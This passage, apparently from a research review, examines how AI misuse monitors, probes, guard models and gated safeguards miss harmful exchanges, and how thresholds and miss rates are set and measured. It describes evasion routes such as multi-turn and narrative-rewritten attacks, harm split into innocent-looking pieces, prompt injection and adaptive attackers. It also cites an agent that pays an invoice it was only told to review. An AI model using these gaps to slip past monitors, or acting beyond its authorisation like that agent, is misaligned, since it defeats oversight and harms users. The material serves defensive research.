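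Scarce training data probably explains part of the gap. The training set contained 1,928 short attacks but only 41 multi-turn ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no training specific to this task, and its miss rate rose much less from short to multi-turn attacks, although it flagged more of the harmless conversations.

### Harm spread over harmless-looking pieces

An attacker can also split a harmful request into parts that don't look dangerous on their own. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues identified this as a weakness of Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which checked the input and output separately. The attacker can scatter the parts through harmless text for the model to reassemble, or get the model to write an answer that makes sense only alongside the question. Anthropic's newer system checks the input and output together.

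With AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, harm can be spread across messages even when no one is trying to hide it. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to review an invoice and pays it instead. The payment goes to the right vendor for the right amount, and every message looks normal. The payment is unsafe only because the user never authorized it.

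Jiao and Anderson tested whether guard models notice such mismatches. They used pairs of agent records with the same messages and final action. The records differed only in the description of the tool the agent called, which in one record lacked some information, making the call unsafe. They measured how often each of three guard models gave the unsafe record the higher score, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. All three models performed at or below chance. On pairs in which one record contained openly harmful content, all three were right more than 70% of the time.

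The guard models' internal activations contained the missing distinction. A simple linear readout of a middle layer ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly, and up to 98% in general-purpose models. When the researchers removed the same information from the description of a tool that the agent never called, the readout was near chance, as it should be. The signal weakened toward the last layer, which a guard model uses to produce its verdict.

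The direction for unsafe tool use was almost unrelated to the direction for harmful content, with a cosine similarity near zero through most layers of the two general-purpose models. Two estimates of the same direction from separate halves of the data had a similarity of up to 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in the other, so noise alone does not explain the difference between the two directions. A probe trained only on harmful content could therefore miss unsafe tool use even though the activations it reads contain the evidence.

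Training on both kinds of harm helps, but the benefit transfers poorly to new test sets. Jiao and Anderson trained a linear probe on six sets of agent records and measured its macro-F1, which combines misses and false alarms. On unseen records from the same sets, the probe scored 80.7 out of 100 and the best guard model scored 62.3. When they left each test set out of training, the probe scored 62.6 and the guard model 61.1.

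### Harmful assistance is harder to detect than harmful requests

An estimator can also detect a harmful request but miss the harmful help that follows. Alfano and colleagues tested their cyber probe on each separately. When they set it to flag at most 1% of the harmless conversations in their validation data, it detected 71.4% of harmful requests and 62.3% of harmful assistance. At the 5% limit used for their main results, it detected 94.7% of the requests and 92.4% of the assistance.

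The remaining gap of about two percentage points is small, but assistance made up 70% of the harmful chunks. At these rates, the probe missed about 400 harmful requests and 1,330 pieces of harmful assistance, so assistance accounted for more than three quarters of its misses.

The text monitors in the study had much larger gaps. At the 5% setting, Kimi K3 caught 84.9% of harmful requests but 67.5% of harmful assistance, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught 81.3% and 39.4%. This may be because people often state their purpose in a request, while assistance may consist of commands that also appear in legitimate work. Alfano and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests an estimator only on requests will probably underestimate how much it misses.

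### Dual-use requests

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. A user might ask about a piece of malware to deploy it or to clean up after it, and the two requests would use mostly the same words. Schwarz (2026) tested whether probes can tell such requests apart in *The Entanglement Wall*. The main test used 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate, on the same topic and in similar form.

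Schwarz trained probes for five open models on the usual kind of data, a mix of plainly harmful requests and ordinary instructions. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It was between 0.996 and 0.999 on standard test data but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the matched pairs.

The kind of error depended on the type of probe. The main probes score a request along the direction between the average harmful and the average harmless training example. Schwarz also trained logistic regression, support vector machine and small neural network probes on the same data. Schwarz set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of plainly harmful requests, then kept it fixed.

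| Probes | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate counterparts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average-difference probes | 0% to 5.7% | 68.6% to 98.6% |
| Three other types | 32.9% to 80.0% | 0% to 21.4% |

The average-difference probes mostly detected the topic, so they blocked defenders' requests as well as attackers' requests. The other types of probe let most defenders' requests through but missed at least a third of the harmful requests. All of these probes used the maximum of each activation over the tokens, so relying on the last token did not cause the failure.

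Vocabulary seems to explain much of the success on standard data. A classifier that only counted words or short strings of letters reached an AUROC of at least 0.976 on that data, but no more than 0.567 on the matched pairs. McKenzie and colleagues found signs of similar shortcuts in their probes for high-stakes situations. A harmless sentence about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit scored high, and jokes about serious subjects lowered scores.

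The activations contain more than vocabulary. When Schwarz trained probes directly on matched pairs and tested them on other pairs, AUROC was between 0.980 and 0.995 for the three models. But language models had written the pairs, and text-only classifiers trained the same way also did well, so some of this success may come from quirks of the generated wording. Even an estimator that read the text perfectly could not decide every real case, because it cannot verify whether a user is authorized to do the work.

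### Noisy and disputed labels

When labelers disagree about which requests are harmful, the training labels become inconsistent. Suppose labelers mark 60% of a group of nearly identical requests as harmful and the rest as harmless. The training loss is lowest when the estimator gives every request in the group a score of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the estimator would miss all the harmful requests in the group.

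Label errors also distort the measured miss rate. If the estimator correctly gives a low score to a harmless exchange that was labeled harmful, the result counts as a miss, while a real miss counts as a correct decision if the harmful exchange was labeled harmless. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmful exchanges, and the labelers recognize 900 of them. If the estimator misses 45 of those 900 and 60 of the other 100, the measured miss rate is 5%, but the true rate is 10.5%.

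Alfano and colleagues found evidence of labeling errors in their own data, which a language model had labeled. In conversations that contained some harm, their probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labeled harmless, compared with 0.80% in entirely harmless conversations. The researchers read these flagged chunks, and many appeared to be harmful. The probe's actual false-positive rate is therefore probably lower than reported. Its actual miss rate could be higher, because the probe learned from labels produced by the same process and may overlook the same kinds of harm.

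Labeling errors do not account for the failures in this section. Schwarz had a language model judge 900 requests from matched pairs without seeing the original labels, and the model agreed with 94.2% of the labels. Excluding the pairs where it disagreed with a label changed the AUROC by at most 0.023, far less than the drop from standard data to matched pairs. Kramár and colleagues also suspect labeling errors in their data, but still believe their classifiers have much room to improve.

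### Does an estimator share its model's blind spots?

A probe can use only what its model computes. If the model does not represent a request as dangerous, the probe cannot detect the danger, and the model is also less likely to refuse. This is consistent with Karne's finding that a probe caught far fewer of the requests Gemma answered than of those it refused. But a model can also represent a danger internally without acting on it, as the guard models in Jiao and Anderson's test did, and a probe can then detect danger that the model's output misses.

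*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether a monitor works better with activations from the run in which a model misbehaved than with activations from the same model reading an altered copy of the transcript.

The researchers gave models questions with two possible answers. In one task they added a hint from the user, and in another they planted an instruction in data that a tool returned. A monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint or instruction. The researchers made three altered copies of each transcript by paraphrasing the input, putting the whole conversation into one message, or adding a system prompt. They trained a separate monitor on each version to predict what had happened in the original run.

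The original activations helped only a little. On the hint task, monitors that used them had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models, at most 0.014 higher than the best altered version. The difference was often larger on questions where paraphrasing changed whether the hint had affected the model's answer.

Most of the information these monitors used was therefore available whenever the model read roughly the same text. The monitors could still miss the same dangerous requests, because the same model processed every copy. If it consistently misunderstood some kind of request, every monitor's input would reflect that misunderstanding. The tasks also concerned models that follow hints or planted instructions, so the small lead of 0.014 may not carry over to detecting misuse.

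Combining a probe with a different model gives more direct evidence. McKenzie and colleagues averaged their probe's scores with those of a small fine-tuned text model that was less accurate than the probe. The combination still did better than the probe alone, so the two cannot have made all the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues also got better results by combining probes with separate classifiers. But McKenzie and colleagues used the second model only when the probe was uncertain, so it could not correct cases where the probe had confidently scored a dangerous request as safe.

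## Setting the threshold and measuring the miss rate

An operator can change the miss rate by moving the threshold, without retraining the estimator. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones, so the miss rate depends partly on how many false alarms the operator will accept.

### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

A score p is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of harm, so that 20% of the exchanges with a score of 0.2 are harmful. Let c_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless exchange and c_FN the cost of missing a harmful one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging an exchange has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP, which rearranges to

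p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

This rule comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold is 1%.

Suppose an exchange has a 5% chance of being harmful, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1. Flagging the exchange has an expected loss of 0.95. Letting it through has an expected loss of 0.45 at the first ratio and 4.95 at the second, so only the second operator should flag it. If the exchange turns out to be harmful, the first operator has a miss, even though the score was accurate and the threshold was the best one for that ratio.

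A false alarm does more harm when the safeguard blocks flagged answers than when it only runs a second check on them. An unnecessary second check wastes a little computation, so the threshold can be low in that case.

A probe's raw score is rarely calibrated for live traffic, because harmful examples make up a far larger share of the training data than of live requests. Suppose half the training examples are harmful but only 1 in 10,000 live requests is. A score of 0.99 means odds of harm of 99 to 1 in the training data but about 1 to 101 in live traffic, a probability of about 1%. An operator who wants to flag every request with at least a 1% chance of harm should therefore set the raw-score threshold near 0.99, not 0.01.

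### How Google DeepMind weighted its errors

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates. They gave false positives on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2. They explain that real attacks are very rare and that they want to flag almost no ordinary prompts but can accept flagging an occasional security question. Their validation data contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the weight of 2 affected the test scores but not the threshold.

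These weights apply to rates, not to single errors, so they do not mean that one false alarm is ten times as bad as one miss. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 harmful requests among 10 million, one percentage point of the false-positive rate is about 100,000 requests, and one percentage point of the miss rate is 10. If the 100,000 false alarms together count ten times as much as the 10 misses, each miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms.

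The researchers originally gave misses a weight of 1 but raised it because the miss rates were extremely high. The table shows the results for the probe design they selected.

| | Weight of 1 for misses | Weight of 5 for misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 9.96% | 3.03% |
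| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The higher weight roughly halved the miss rate on short attacks and roughly tripled the false-positive rates. The researchers also used the weights to choose which training seed to keep, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

### Recall at a low false-positive rate

The harm from a miss is hard to quantify, so many developers set a limit on false alarms and report recall at that limit. Alfano and colleagues gave their probe separate thresholds for requests and for the model's assistance, because harmless requests and harmless assistance score differently. They then moved both thresholds together until the probe flagged at most 1% of the harmless validation conversations (the stricter setting) or 5% (the looser one). With the thresholds fixed, they tested the probe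 on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cyber requests, each sent in isolation.

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 67.6% | 32.4% | 2.00% |
| Looser | 78.7% | 21.3% | 5.73% |

At these rates, moving to the looser setting in the example service would catch 111 more harmful requests and add about 373,000 false alarms, or about 3,400 for each extra catch. The change would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 3,400 times as harmful as a false alarm. But the harmless test requests were all about cybersecurity. On ordinary coding sessions, the looser setting raised the share flagged only from 0.09% to 0.56%, which would mean about 420 false alarms for each extra catch.

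The observed false-positive rates also matter when comparing monitors. At the stricter setting, the probe caught more harmful requests than the text monitor Kimi K3, which caught 57.6%. But Kimi K3 flagged only 0.13% of the harmless requests, so part of the probe's higher recall comes from its more permissive threshold.

A high AUROC does not guarantee good recall at a low false-positive rate. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that predicted whether an AI agent would carry out an instruction planted in data from a tool. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 harmful cases. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that would flag too much harmless traffic to be practical.

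Each repeated check adds another chance of a false alarm, as each extra token does under maximum pooling. With a false-positive rate of 5% per check, ten independent checks will flag a harmless conversation 40% of the time. An operator who wants to limit false alarms per conversation therefore needs a stricter threshold for each check, which causes more misses.

### Reasoning before judging

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that this can raise overall accuracy but cause more misses when few false alarms are acceptable. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a guard model and tested it with and without reasoning on prompts and responses from several public datasets. Reasoning raised its overall accuracy, but when they set the threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless texts, it lowered recall from 40.0%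 to 13.8%.

The score in these tests was the probability the model assigned to the verdict "unsafe". Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, even when the verdict was wrong. In another test, the score of one harmless text rose from 0.09 to 0.99 as the model reasoned.

A threshold that flags only 1% of harmless texts must exceed the scores of the other 99%. If several percent of harmless texts score almost 1, the threshold must be even closer to 1, and most harmful texts fall below it. When the model didn't reason, its wrong verdicts tended to have more moderate scores, so a higher threshold could remove many false alarms while keeping more of the correct detections.

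In one exception, a test of detecting unsupported answers to questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B had a recall of 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without it, again at a 1% false-positive rate. Reasoning had produced few false alarms on that dataset in the first place. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%. Chegini and colleagues tested this averaging on unsupported answers but not on harmful content, and they studied guard models rather than probes. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

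### What a test with no misses can show

Suppose an estimator catches all 300 harmful exchanges in a test. If its true miss rate were 1% and the exchanges were independent, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but it cannot show that the miss rate is zero.

More generally, if n independent tests produce no misses, the upper 95% limit on the miss rate is about 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Showing that a miss rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmful exchanges with no misses.

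When a test produces misses, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact upper limit on the true miss rate. This limit is the highest miss rate that would produce that many misses or fewer at least 5% of the time. For 15 misses in 300 exchanges, the observed miss rate is 5% and the upper limit is about 7.6%.

A monitor's true rate of catches or false alarms can be above zero even when a test finds none. Gao's monitor caught none of 38 harmful cases, which is consistent with a true recall of up to about 8%. One of the text monitors that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. They calculate that its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.12%, which would mean 12,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions.

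These limits assume that the tests are independent and representative. Ten rewordings of one request may all fail for the same reason, so they provide much less evidence than ten different requests. Catching 300 plainly worded requests is weak evidence that an estimator will catch disguised ones.

### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed limit

Risk control is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps the miss rate or the false-positive rate below a limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that check an answer while the model is writing it. To limit misses, an operator would proceed as follows:

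1. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, ε.
2. Collect n labeled harmful exchanges that played no part in training and that resemble those the monitor will meet in use.
3. For each candidate threshold, run the monitor on all n exchanges and count the number k that it never flags at any point.
4. Calculate a slightly pessimistic miss rate, (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1), which treats the next harmful exchange as if it were a miss.
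5. Choose the highest threshold at which this rate is no more than ε.

With 199 harmful exchanges and a limit of 5%, the chosen threshold may miss up to 9 of them, because (9 + 1) ÷ 200 = 5%. A limit below 0.5% can't be guaranteed with this sample, because even a threshold with no misses gives (0 + 1) ÷ 200 = 0.5%.

The guarantee holds on average over the sets of exchanges the operator might have collected, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold with too many misses. A stricter version replaces the rate in step 4 with an upper confidence limit. With the 95% Clopper–Pearson limit, the threshold may miss only 4 of the 199 exchanges, so it has to be lower and causes more false alarms.

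To limit false alarms instead, the operator uses harmless exchanges and chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies the limit. Gao shows that guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. By the same formula, a limit of 1% takes 299. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 suitable cases, too few to set a threshold for a limit of 5% or even 10%.

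Limiting one type of error leaves the other uncontrolled. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used a related method to limit false alarms in email screening. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the false-positive rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but recall also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%, so the miss rate roughly doubled.

Limiting one type of error increases the other less when the scores separate harmful from harmless exchanges well. Schirmer and colleagues limited false alarms on two collections of harmful conversations. A monitor trained for the first collection caught nearly everything in it, while Llama Guard caught less than 80% of the second. They limited misses only in a test of detecting wrong answers to mathematics problems. The miss rate stayed within the limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms.

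*C-SafeGen* (2026) applies a similar guarantee to the model's answer. A guardrail checks each claim as the model generates it, and the method calculates an upper limit on the risk that the finished answer is unsafe.

### Certifying a guard model that gives no score

Some guard models return only "block" or "allow", so the operator has no threshold to adjust. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) changes the guard model's instructions instead. Its simpler method generates 20 candidate prompts, counts the attacks each one misses in a separate dataset, and calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on each prompt's miss rate. It discards prompts whose limit is above the target and picks the remaining one that allows the largest number of harmless inputs.

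The best of 20 candidates may look good partly by luck. The method corrects for this by dividing the acceptable chance of error by 20, so an overall chance of 10% becomes 0.5% per candidate.

The researchers set target miss rates of 10%, 20% and 30% for prompt-injection attacks, which use planted instructions to take control of a model. Every certified prompt met its target on new test data. But in 4 of 12 settings, none of the 20 candidate prompts could be certified. A second method, CRISP, uses limited feedback from certification to write better candidates. It found a certifiable prompt in all 12 settings.

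Stricter targets led to more blocked inputs. On one dataset, with gpt-4o-mini as the guard model, CRISP's prompt for the 30% target blocked 14% of harmless inputs and missed 20% of attacks. Its prompt for the 10% target blocked 42% of harmless inputs and missed 2% of attacks, far fewer than the target allowed.

### When the guarantee no longer holds

Risk control assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that the exchanges in the calibration set and those in deployment could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. Attackers deliberately break this assumption. If a monitor misses 5% of attacks and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, there is a 64% chance at least one gets through. The attacker can then reuse whatever worked, and the monitor may miss most of the attacks that follow. A calibration set collected beforehand cannot represent attacks chosen in this way.

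Jawad and colleagues say that their certificate does not cover attackers who adapt. They tested this case separately by allowing up to 100 attempts per attack. With a prompt from MIPROv2, an optimizer that does not limit misses, 80% of attacks succeeded at least once within 40 attempts. With CRISP's prompt for the 10% target, no more than 7% succeeded after 100 attempts, but that prompt also blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

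The guarantee can also fail when no one is attacking the monitor. Gao set thresholds to limit false alarms to 10% of cases, but two of the monitors reached 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks, even though the agent, monitors and thresholds were unchanged. Gao calculates that the monitor that reached 18.7% would have had only about a 0.2% chance of exceeding the limit by this much if the new tasks had come from the same distribution as the old ones.

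An operator can restore the guarantee by recalibrating on newly labeled exchanges. To limit misses, these must include harmful exchanges from current traffic. Such exchanges are rare, and the ones the estimator misses are hard to find.

### Harmful outputs that a small test overlooks

Whether a missed request leads to harm also depends on chance, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If harmful answers are rare, a tester who samples only a few responses will probably see none and might conclude that missing the request is harmless.

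*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

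An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its errors add up over so many samples. If it wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, it would flag at least one of the 10,000 answers for 63% of requests, even if the model always refused. The figures for 10,000 answers may therefore be too high.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, drew k answers from the altered model, and corrected for the change:

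estimated probability of harm = (1 ÷ k) × the sum of hᵢ × p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

Here hᵢ is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 if not, p(xᵢ) is the probability of that answer under the original model, and q(xᵢ) is its probability under the altered one. Suppose half the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of those is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is then 0.5 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 2,000. About 250 of 500 answers sampled from the altered model would be harmful, whereas 500 answers from the original model would probably include no harmful ones.

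In the experiments, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single prompts and on models that do not reason before answering.

Angell and colleagues had another model make 25 slightly reworded versions of each request, without trying to disguise the request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence that other wordings of the same request are low-risk.

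The researchers also used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had rewordings in both groups. Predicting the risk of new requests would be harder.

These estimates describe a model without a risk estimator. The same method could in principle measure how often the model gives a harmful answer that the estimator misses, by setting hᵢ to 1 only for such answers. Calculating p(xᵢ) already requires running the original model on the sampled answer, which produces the activations a probe needs.

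## How a miss keeps the other safeguards from acting

A system can give a harmful answer that one of its safeguards would have stopped, because the estimator scored the exchange as safe and the safeguard never ran. Improving the safeguard does not help in such a case. The system has to flag more exchanges or apply the safeguard to some that it does not flag.

### A probe that switches on a refusal head

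SafeSwitch, whose released probe Doda tested on disguised requests, is a simple example of a gated safeguard. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, describe its two parts, a probe and a refusal head. Every language model has an output head, a set of weights T that turns the last layer's activations h into a score for each possible next token. The refusal head is a further set of weights, R, which raises the scores of tokens that lead to a refusal. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

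next-token probabilities = softmax((T + R) × h) if p > 0.5

next-token probabilities = softmax(T × h) otherwise

The second line is the original model. If the risk score p is 0.49, the refusal head has no effect, however good it is.

The risk score is the estimated probability that the request is harmful multiplied by the estimated probability that the model will comply with it. Multiplying them makes sense because a harmful answer requires both, but moderate doubt about each is enough to keep the refusal head off. For example, if both estimates are 0.7, the score is 0.49.

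Han and colleagues compared the gated refusal head with one that was always on. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| | No refusal head | Always on | Gated by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 58.11% | 2.33% | 6.56% |
| Score on harmless requests that look harmful (higher is better) | 73.5 | 36.5 | 62.5 |
| Score for following ordinary instructions (higher is better) | 32.58 | 17.17 | 30.60 |

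The gate exists because the refusal head does so much damage to ordinary answers. With the gate, the model answers 6.56% of the harmful requests, compared with 2.33% without it. The difference probably comes mostly from requests the probe failed to flag, although the gated head also starts later, after the model has written three tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B the gap was about twice as large, at 11.11% against 2.78%.

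The probe tended to do worst on the kinds of request that the model was most willing to answer. In one request it missed, the user listed a harmful instruction alongside two harmless ones. These tests were fairly easy for the refusal head because its training included refusals to requests from the same benchmark. When the refusal head was trained only on requests from another benchmark, the model answered 29.56% of the SORRY-Bench requests, so a safeguard can fail even when it runs.

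In the tests described earlier, a SafeSwitch-style probe for OLMo3-7B caught 95.0% of plain harmful requests but 63.6% of the same requests in disguise. Doda points out that the refusal head never runs on the requests the probe misses, which go straight to normal generation. Doda measured detection but not whether the model gave harmful answers. The version of SafeSwitch in the table above also reads the first three tokens of the answer, so its miss rate on disguised requests could be different.

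### How recall multiplies in a cascade

In a cascade, a harmful exchange has to pass two tests before the system stops it. The first stage must flag it, and the second stage must then act correctly. The overall recall is therefore a product:

cascade recall = first stage's recall × second stage's recall on the exchanges it receives

The table uses Doda's two figures for the first stage. The second stage's recall of 0.9 is invented.

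| First stage's recall | Second stage's recall | Cascade recall | Missed per 1,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.855 | 145 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 50 |
| 0.636 | 0.9 | 0.572 | 428 |
| 0.636 | 1 | 0.636 | 364 |

Even with a perfect second stage, overall recall cannot exceed the first stage's recall. When the first stage catches 63.6% of requests, perfecting the second stage would catch 64 more per 1,000, while restoring the first stage to 95% would catch 283 more.

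The second factor has to be measured on exchanges that the first stage flagged. A developer who tests the second stage separately on all kinds of harmful requests gets a different number. Suppose the second stage catches 90% of all harmful requests and the first stage catches 63.6%. The cascade then catches anywhere from 53.6%, if the first stage flagged all the requests that the second stage misses, to 63.6%, if it flagged none of them.

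If instead both classifiers check every exchange and either can stop it, a request gets through only when both miss it. That would happen 3.6% of the time (0.364 × 0.1) if their errors were independent. But the operator has to run the second classifier on all traffic, and each classifier adds its own false alarms.

The model may also refuse a request that the cascade missed, which adds a last factor:

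harmful answers = harmful requests × (1 − cascade recall) × share of missed requests that the model answers

The last factor must also be measured on the missed requests. In Karne's test of indirectly worded requests, Gemma answered about 73% of the requests that the probe missed but only about 53% of the whole set. For 428 misses, the first rate would give an estimate of 312 harmful answers, and the second would give 227.

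### Telling a silent gate from a weak safeguard

If a developer looks only at the final outputs, a safeguard that is never triggered looks the same as one that runs but has no effect. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) reports a case in which a detector decided when to correct a model's output. Calibration showed no problem, but the detector never triggered on the 2,400 outputs the system was built for, so the results were the same as with no correction. It did trigger on about 7% of other outputs, where the correction did harm. Before the experiment, the researchers had planned a separate check of the detector. Without that check, they would have concluded that the correction had no effect. This detector looked for outputs that needed correcting rather than misuse, but a developer of any safeguard triggered by a detector could make the same mistake.

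Testing the safeguard with and without its gate is one way to separate the two failures. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *REACT* with an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their method adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations at the third token of the reasoning, which pushes the model toward a refusal. A linear gate turns this change on or off.

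| | Unprotected | Change applied to everything | Change applied by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe outputs, first harmful set | 29.06% | 82.05% | 82.05% |
| Safe outputs, second harmful set | 47.48% | 75.11% | 74.96% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5.33% | 10.67% | 5.40% |

On the first harmful set, the gated and ungated versions of REACT produced exactly the same text, so the gate's misses made no difference. On the second, they made a difference of 0.15 percentage points. Nearly all the remaining unsafe outputs came after REACT had changed the activations, so a better gate would hardly have helped. In SafeSwitch, by contrast, the gate probably accounted for most of the remaining harmful answers. However, Zhang and colleagues trained REACT's gate on direct harmful requests and warn that it may behave differently in another domain or with other users.

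REACT also shows that waiting for better evidence can make an intervention less effective. A separate probe predicted unsafe outputs better as the reasoning went on, with an AUROC of 0.648 from the prompt alone, 0.714 at the third token and 0.750 at the fifth. But the same change to the activations worked less well when made later, raising the share of safe outputs by 49 percentage points at the third token, 27 at the fifth and 8 to 12 at the seventh to ninth. A gate that fires late may therefore catch a request without preventing the harm, though this matters less for a safeguard that stops the answer.

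Accurate risk scores do not guarantee a safer system either. *False Floors* (2026) examines cascades that send requests with high predicted risk to one model and all others to a cheap model. Of the 96 cascades that used both models, 16 produced less harm on new data than a mixture of models with the same planned budget, by at most 0.47 points. Six of those 16 cost more than the mixture in practice.

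### A bound on the remaining risk

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) derives an upper limit on the probability that a gated system gives an unsafe answer. Its system, SAFE-PRO, handles images as well as text. In the main example, a user uploads a picture of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner and asks the model to follow the instructions on the labels. Mixing the two products releases toxic chlorine gas, but the user may intend to use only one. When the gate fires, SAFE-PRO asks what the user intends, and it can ask up to three questions in a conversation.

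The gate checks each step of the model's reasoning and computes

u = α × uncertainty + β × risk

The uncertainty and the risk score both lie between 0 and 1, and their weights, α and β, add up to 1. The uncertainty is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it wrote. The risk score comes from a small network that reads the model's activations at the end of the step. The gate fires if u is at least 0.65.

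Cai and colleagues call a step critical if continuing from it without intervention would lead to an unsafe answer with at least some chosen probability, ρ. Their bound is

P(unsafe answer) ≤ m × (ξ + δ) + P(B)

where

- m is an upper limit on the average number of critical steps in a conversation
- ξ is the share of critical steps that the gate might miss
- δ is the highest probability that a question fails to resolve the danger, for example because the model gives a dangerous answer after the user confirms a harmful intent
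- B is the event that a critical step triggers the gate after the system has used up its questions.

The proof assumes that an unsafe answer requires at least one of these three failures, and it adds up their probabilities to get an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe answer. With invented values of m = 1, ξ = 5%, δ = 4% and P(B) = 1%, the limit is 10%. If ξ rises to 36.4%, the limit becomes 41.4%, and perfect questions (δ = 0) would only lower it to 37.4%. As in a cascade, a better intervention cannot help at steps where no intervention happens. With three critical steps per conversation at this higher ξ, the limit would exceed 100% and be uninformative.

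The researchers also worked out when the gate cannot miss a critical step. They assume that the risk score is never wrong by more than ε, so its value at a critical step is at least ρ − ε. The uncertainty cannot be negative, so u is at least β × (ρ − ε). The gate will therefore catch every critical step if

threshold ≤ β × (ρ − ε)

For example, with β = 0.5, ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the threshold could be no higher than 0.4.

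SAFE-PRO's default settings do not meet this condition. Both weights are 0.5, so when the model is heading toward a dangerous answer with the maximum risk score of 1 and no uncertainty, u is only 0.5 and the gate does not trigger. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the model's safety training to handle such steps. A lower threshold would catch them, but the system would also ask more questions and reach its question limit more often.

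In tests with simulated users who had harmful intentions, 15.83% of conversations ended in an unsafe answer when the gate used both the risk score and the uncertainty. The rate was 21.45% with only the risk score, 30.82% with only the uncertainty, and 38.50% when the system asked no questions. In theory, a gate that uses only the risk score can meet the no-miss condition at a threshold of 0.65, but it did worse than the combined gate, possibly because the limit ε on the risk score's error does not hold in practice. The researchers measured an average calibration error of 0.046 but note that an average does not rule out large errors at particular steps.

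### Protecting requests that the gate calls safe

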